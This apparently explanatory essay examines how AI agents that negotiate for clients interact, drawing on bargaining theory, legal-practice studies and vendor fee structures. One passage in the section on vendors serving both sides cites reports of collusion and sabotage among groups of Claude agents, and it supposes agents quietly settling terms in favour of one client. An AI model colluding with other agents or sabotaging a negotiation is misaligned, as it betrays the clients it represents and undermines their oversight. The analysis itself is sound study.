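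The New Jersey figures also show how slowly clients learn about even a large effect. Hiring a lawyer raised an employer's win rate from 19% to 45% when the union had one. By the formula above, a town would need about 47 cases with a lawyer and 47 without to detect this difference reliably, but most towns went to arbitration only a few times. Employers used lawyers in 57% of their first cases and in 68% from the fifth case onwards, though the evidence for this increase is weak. Although towns could also learn from each other, the use of lawyers took most of two decades to become nearly universal.

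The lawyers did not make their clients' demands more extreme. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with a lawyer offered pay rises about 0.6 percentage points higher than those without, and after that lawyers had no measurable effect on the offers. Ashenfelter and colleagues take the early difference as a sign that lawyers corrected their clients' overconfidence. The rules encourage this, because an unreasonable offer is likely to lose and a loss counts against the lawyer's record. In procurement, by contrast, a deal lost because an agent overreached may never enter its record.

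Clients can also misjudge an agent by forgetting its fee. Ashenfelter and colleagues use figures from a court arbitration programme in Pittsburgh. When the defendant had no lawyer, plaintiffs were awarded 60% of what they claimed on their own and 82% with a lawyer. A typical fee of one third of the award reduces the 82% to 55%, so hiring a lawyer left them slightly worse off. When the defendant had a lawyer, hiring one raised the plaintiff's award from 24% to 65%, or 43% after the fee, which left them much better off.

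All of this assumes that clients want the agent with the best results, but some would rather keep control. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each knowing privately what the chips were worth to them. Over three games, participants could use an AI advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on their own ideas, and a delegate that acted for them, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advisor was the favourite of 44% of participants and the delegate of 19%, but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. With the advisor and the coach, people often changed or ignored good suggestions.

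The delegate's proposals also raised gains by 21.6% for players who weren't using it. Clients who look only at their own results would give an agent no credit for this, so their choices wouldn't favour agents that help other players.

The chip game is very different from a supply contract, and a company that needs thousands of small deals can't approve each move. Still, clients of the procurement firm Lio also begin by approving every round. At that stage, a vendor may attract them with good controls rather than better deals, and the agent will be about as tough as the person who approves its offers.

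## What vendors would build and sell

When a purchasing manager approves every offer, it hardly matters which vendor's agent drafts them, because the manager decides when to concede. This complicates the second premise, which requires agents from different vendors to differ in toughness and to keep differing. Whether they do depends on the product. A vendor can sell an agent that bargains the same way for every client, or one whose toughness each client can adjust. It can also publish the rules its agents follow and promise never to make exceptions.

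The argument about selection applies best to agents with a fixed character, because a client who wants a tougher agent has to switch vendors. If the agent is adjustable, selection acts on clients' instructions, which they can change without switching. Rigid instructions would then spread towards the same stable share as before, probably faster, but the vendors' market shares would not change.

Vertice's agent is adjustable in this way. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that instructions to be ruthless raised an agent's result in Project Swap by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a stronger model raised it six times as much. So any lasting differences between vendors may be mainly in skill.

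The vendor still picks the default setting, though, and can recommend a better one. A client may need data from thousands of negotiations to learn which setting earns more, and a large vendor has that data. If clients follow its advice, the vendor's own interests affect how tough the agents are.

### Why a client might want an agent that can't concede

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) explains why a client might give up the power to adjust. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Announcing $16,000 as a final offer achieves little if the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so they would rather lose the house than raise the offer.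 A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house.

A buyer can also commit to a price by using a representative instead of a bet. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000, and the board can't meet again for several months. The agent wins if the seller knows this and hasn't already made a commitment of their own. If both sides commit to incompatible prices, there is no sale, just as when two rigid agents meet.

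A representative may also have reasons of its own not to give way. Schelling points out that an insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect when later accidents occur. An AI vendor is in a similar position, because if its agent gives way to one seal maker, hundreds of other suppliers may hear of it.

Commitments of this kind can fail if the seller can reach the third party. The seller could offer the holder of the bet a small sum to cancel it, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the holder with nothing. Schelling imagines institutions that depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, so nobody would bother to ask them to. A vendor could become such an institution by publishing a rule that no client can change a price limit for 90 days.

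In 1991 the economists Fershtman, Judd and Kalai found that when both sides hire agents under contracts that everyone can see, the contracts can support cooperative outcomes that the clients couldn't reach by themselves. In the seal negotiation, the pump maker could agree to pay its agent only if the price is $95,000 or less, and the seal maker could agree to pay its agent only if the price is $95,000 or more. The agents would settle at $95,000, and neither company could gain by changing its own contract alone. But the same is true of $104,000 or any other price in the range, so the companies are back in the demand game with all its possible splits.

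*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* similarly shows that players can reach a fully efficient outcome in equilibrium if they can make commitments that depend on what the other side commits to. But every other feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone is an equilibrium too. A vendor might publish the rule "split evenly with any agent that has the same rule, and otherwise insist on half". It would be good for the market to settle on this rule, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

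Keeping the contract secret weakens all of this, as Katz showed in another 1991 paper. If the seal maker can't see the contract, its decision can't depend on the terms. Whatever price the seal maker insists on, the pump maker does best with an agent that accepts any worthwhile deal at that price. The seal maker can work this out, so it expects a flexible agent and bargains accordingly. The exceptions are cases where no available contract would align the agent's interests with the client's. For example, if every vendor charges in a way that makes agents reluctant to concede, the seal maker can predict that reluctance without seeing the contract.

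### The client behind the agent

Like an attested price limit, an agent's refusal to concede has little effect if its client can overrule it, and most clients will want to keep that power. If a vendor advertises the point at which a human takes over, the seal maker has good reason to let the talks stall and wait for that person.

How long the bluff lasts depends on how likely the client is to intervene. Suppose a flexible seller's agent can accept 0.3 of the surplus from a rigid buyer's agent, or hold out for half and hope that the buyer intervenes. If an impasse costs nothing beyond the surplus, holding out is better on average when the chance of intervention is above 60%. If an impasse costs each side another half of the surplus, the chance has to be above 80%. A more costly impasse therefore makes a rigid agent slightly more believable, but it also makes the client more likely to intervene.

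A vendor could remove the doubt by locking the limit, but the client would then be unable to change it, even if someone had mistyped it or the rival supplier had withdrawn its quote. Few purchasing departments would accept that for an important contract. They might accept it for office chairs, because a failed negotiation would do little harm and nobody wants to spend time overruling an agent to save $200.

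### Who pays for a failed negotiation

*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a seller whose contract with an intermediary must both motivate the intermediary to work well and strengthen the seller's position against the buyer. Software needs no reward for its effort, but the vendor that designs and tunes it does, and the form of that reward can lead the vendor to favour tough agents.

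Suppose again that rigid agents demand 0.7 of the surplus and that, in an impasse, each side loses half the surplus on top of the missed deal. The stable share of rigid agents is then 20%, and both kinds of agent leave their clients with an average of 0.46 per negotiation. A rigid agent closes 80% of its talks, which brings in an average of 0.56, but its client loses 0.10 of that through impasses. A flexible agent closes all its talks, so its client's 0.46 comes entirely from deals.

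A vendor that charges 10% of the savings its agent brings in bears none of the losses. On surpluses of $30,000, it earns $1,680 per negotiation from a rigid agent and $1,380 from a flexible one, although both agents are worth the same to the client before the fee.

The vendor keeps earning more from rigid agents until they make up 40% of the market, which is the stable share when impasses cost nothing. At that point, clients with rigid agents would average 0.22 and clients with flexible ones 0.42. Clients who noticed the gap would leave long before then. But a client comparing its own results would need about 70 negotiations with each kind of agent to detect even this gap reliably, and the pump maker negotiates one contract a quarter.

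A subscription or a flat fee per negotiation removes the gap, because the vendor earns the same whatever the result. A fee per completed deal reverses the gap, because the vendor collects on every negotiation with a flexible agent but on only four in five with a rigid one. The vendor may then start to prefer agents that accept almost anything.

The vendor could also keep its 10% and refund 10% of the client's loss after an impasse. With a loss of $15,000, the refund is $1,500, and the vendor earns $1,380 per negotiation from either kind of agent. But the vendor and the client would have to agree on what a stopped pump line costs, and the client has an incentive to exaggerate it.

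An inflated measure of savings can have the same effect. If the seal maker opens at $125,000 and the vendor counts savings from there, each completed deal is credited with $15,000 that the buyer would have saved anyway by taking the rival quote of $110,000. The vendor loses its fee on that $15,000 too when talks fail. It now earns $2,880 per negotiation from either kind of agent, and with a higher opening quote it would prefer flexible ones.

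### A vendor on both sides of the table

If one vendor represents both the pump maker and the seal maker and takes 10% of each side's gain, it earns $3,000 from a deal at any price between $80,000 and $110,000. If its two agents reach an impasse, it earns nothing and has two dissatisfied clients. It therefore has a strong reason to stop its agents from deadlocking.

The size of the effect depends on how concentrated the market is. As an illustration, let *n* vendors each serve an equal share of a single pool of buyers and sellers, with the same demand and disagreement cost as in the fee example. Each vendor decides how many of its agents to make rigid, and it wants the largest total gain for its clients. If *q* is the vendor's rigid agents as a share of the whole market and *p* is the total rigid share, its clients' total gain is

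*q* × (0.2 − *p*) + (0.5 − 0.2*p*) / *n*.

Adding a rigid agent helps the client who gets it but harms the others, including some of the vendor's own. The vendor stops adding them when 0.2 − *p* − *q* − 0.2/*n* is zero. Since all vendors are alike, *q* is *p*/*n*, and the rigid share comes to

*p* = 0.2 × (*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1).

| Vendors of equal size | Rigid agents | Talks that fail | Average gain |
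|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 7% | 0.4% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.48 |
| 10 | 16% | 2.7% | 0.47 |
| Very many | 20% | 4% | 0.46 |

So concentration favours flexible agents, but vendors would find it hard to keep to them. With five vendors, a client averages 0.54 with a rigid agent and 0.47 with a flexible one, so each vendor has to deny most of its clients an agent that would serve them better. It can't do that if clients set the agent's toughness themselves. A small newcomer would also have little reason to hold back, because if it sold only rigid agents, they would hardly ever negotiate with each other.

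The restraint also depends on vendors serving both sides. Most currently serve buyers, and a vendor whose agents all work for buyers never sees two of them deadlock.

A vendor that represents both sides could settle the terms in favour of one of them. It may know that the pump maker would pay $110,000 and the seal maker would take $80,000, and equal percentage fees give it no reason to prefer any particular price in between. But if the pump maker brings it 400 negotiations a year and the seal maker brings one, the vendor has a reason to favour the pump maker with a price of $82,000. The seal maker sees a completed deal that was $2,000 better than its alternative and has little reason to complain.

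Such an outcome could arise without anyone planning it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and coordination failures in experiments with groups of Claude agents. A vendor could let each agent see only its own client's limit, but then neither agent would know the size of the surplus, and some worthwhile deals would again fail.

### Firms that sell a reputation for cooperation

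Schelling's buyer uses commitment to get a better price. *Disputing Through Agents* (Gilson and Mnookin, 1994) argued that people can also hire a representative to commit themselves to cooperating. In its example, two parties dispute $100 before a judge. Each can hand over all the relevant information or hide whatever is unfavourable. If one hides things, the other has to spend $15 to uncover part of them. If both are open, they get $50 each. If both hide things, they get $35 each. If only one does, that party gets $70 and the other gets $15, so each does better by hiding things, whatever the other does.

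Now each party must hire a lawyer, and some lawyers are known to cooperate while others are "gladiators". Both parties reveal their choice before the case begins. A client who picked a cooperative lawyer but faces a gladiator can then switch to a gladiator at no charge, but nobody can change lawyers later. Starting with a cooperative lawyer is therefore safe, because the client gets $50 if the other side does the same, and otherwise switches and gets the $35 they would have got anyway.

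Gilson and Mnookin think real lawsuits come fairly close to meeting these conditions. The first document names the lawyer, changing lawyers is cheap early on, and a client who changes later has to pay the new lawyer to learn the case. The last condition fails with AI agents, because a client can replace an agent or rewrite its instructions between two messages. The vendor would have to make such changes difficult, for instance by locking the rules of a negotiation once it has begun.

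Lawyers also need a reason to stay cooperative. Clients should be willing to pay extra for a lawyer whom the other side trusts, and a lawyer who betrays that trust loses the extra fees on all future cases. This deters betrayal as long as the lost fees are more than any one client would offer for it. The opposing lawyer has to be able to notice the betrayal, but doesn't have to be able to prove it in court.

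One of Gilson and Mnookin's objections to their own idea is that the lawyers on both sides may quietly prolong a fight to run up their fees. An AI vendor that charged by the message would face the same temptation. Another objection is that a big client may put pressure on its lawyer. They give the example of an auditor that got more than 40% of its revenue from the insurer Equity Funding and failed to uncover a fraud there. The big auditing firm Peat Marwick got 0.5% of its revenue from its largest client.

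Large law firms should therefore be better at resisting pressure, but many pay their lawyers according to the business they bring in, which makes one client very important to one partner. Some clients also say they hire "lawyers, not law firms", which makes the firm's reputation a weaker guarantee. An AI vendor has no partners competing for billings in each negotiation, but a vendor that depends on one large retailer is in much the same position as Equity Funding's auditor.

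Professional rules create a further problem, because they generally let clients direct their lawyer's strategy and dismiss the lawyer at any time. One lawyer whose client wanted to stop cooperating warned the other side by saying "en garde". This protected the lawyer's reputation but arguably breached the client's confidentiality. An AI vendor could build the warning into its product by removing a "cooperative" label from the agent's messages when the client turns off the cooperative rules. Clients who were told about this in advance would have little reason to object.

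Some evidence suggests that such reputations exist. Mnookin discussed the idea with 20 California divorce specialists at a retreat, and five members of an elite association of divorce lawyers later gave longer interviews. Those five largely agreed on which of their colleagues were cooperative and which were combative. The cooperative lawyers exchanged documents informally with each other, and several turned away clients who wanted a fight. Combative lawyers found clients too, so both reputations can survive in the same market.

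Divorce practice was more adversarial in Los Angeles and New York than in San Francisco, which Gilson and Mnookin attribute partly to size, since lawyers in a big city meet the same opponents less often. By that reasoning, a market with six AI vendors should favour cooperation, because the same vendors would face each other repeatedly even if they had a million clients. But complexity works against cooperation, because it makes honest behaviour easier to mistake for betrayal. For example, an agent that truthfully says it can't go above $89,000 looks the same as one that is being stubborn.

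Cooperation here means sharing information and avoiding needless expense. A cooperative lawyer can still press for a large settlement, so a vendor with a reputation for cooperation might reduce impasses without getting its clients worse prices.

### Norms for negotiating agents

In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers fight for a client while respecting a fair outcome. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which relayed the report, Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for agents whose goals conflict, for example when they haggle over a price or salary. It was also considering how often an agent should consult its client, and how wary it should be of other agents without becoming paranoid. The newspaper cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Anthropic declined to comment.

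How often an agent consults its client affects how tough it is. An agent that checks back after every offer gives the counterpart regular chances to get a price limit changed. If the agent can't reach its client before the deadline, the limit can't be changed in time, as with the agent whose board won't meet for months.

Anthropic has also explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. The document would protect a counterpart if the client later denied authorising the deal. If it also showed a price limit, it could make a rigid agent's refusal to concede credible, so the norms would have to specify which parts the other side may read.

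In its report on Project Swap, Anthropic compared AI agents with human representatives. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for their clients, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Anthropic suggested that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent understands its client. That test might catch an agent that holds out for something its client doesn't want.

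Gilson and Mnookin also proposed certification, but they wanted professional associations to certify cooperative lawyers, so that these lawyers would meet each other more often and could punish anyone who stopped cooperating. The two kinds of certification can conflict. Some of the more cooperative agents in Project Swap knowingly accepted a book lower on their client's list so that everybody got one. A body that certified cooperation might approve of that, while one that enforced a duty to get the best result for the client would treat it as a failure.

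A vendor whose agents followed a norm of generosity to everybody would also lose clients to vendors with tougher agents. A norm of generosity only towards agents that follow the same norm would avoid this, provided that agents can recognise each other. A model maker is well placed to introduce such a norm, because several vendors may build on its model and their agents may negotiate with each other. In *‘The Art of the AI Deal’*, Parekh (2026) expects other AI companies to follow Anthropic in teaching their models to negotiate. If they all taught similar norms, vendors' agents would differ less in toughness.

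Counterparts may also influence what vendors sell. CarEdge sells automated negotiation to car buyers, and Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, asks whether businesses should be allowed to refuse to deal with such agents. If they are, car dealers could shut out any vendor whose agents were known for never conceding, and the vendor's more moderate clients would lose access too. A vendor facing that risk would have good reason to limit how tough its clients can make their agents.
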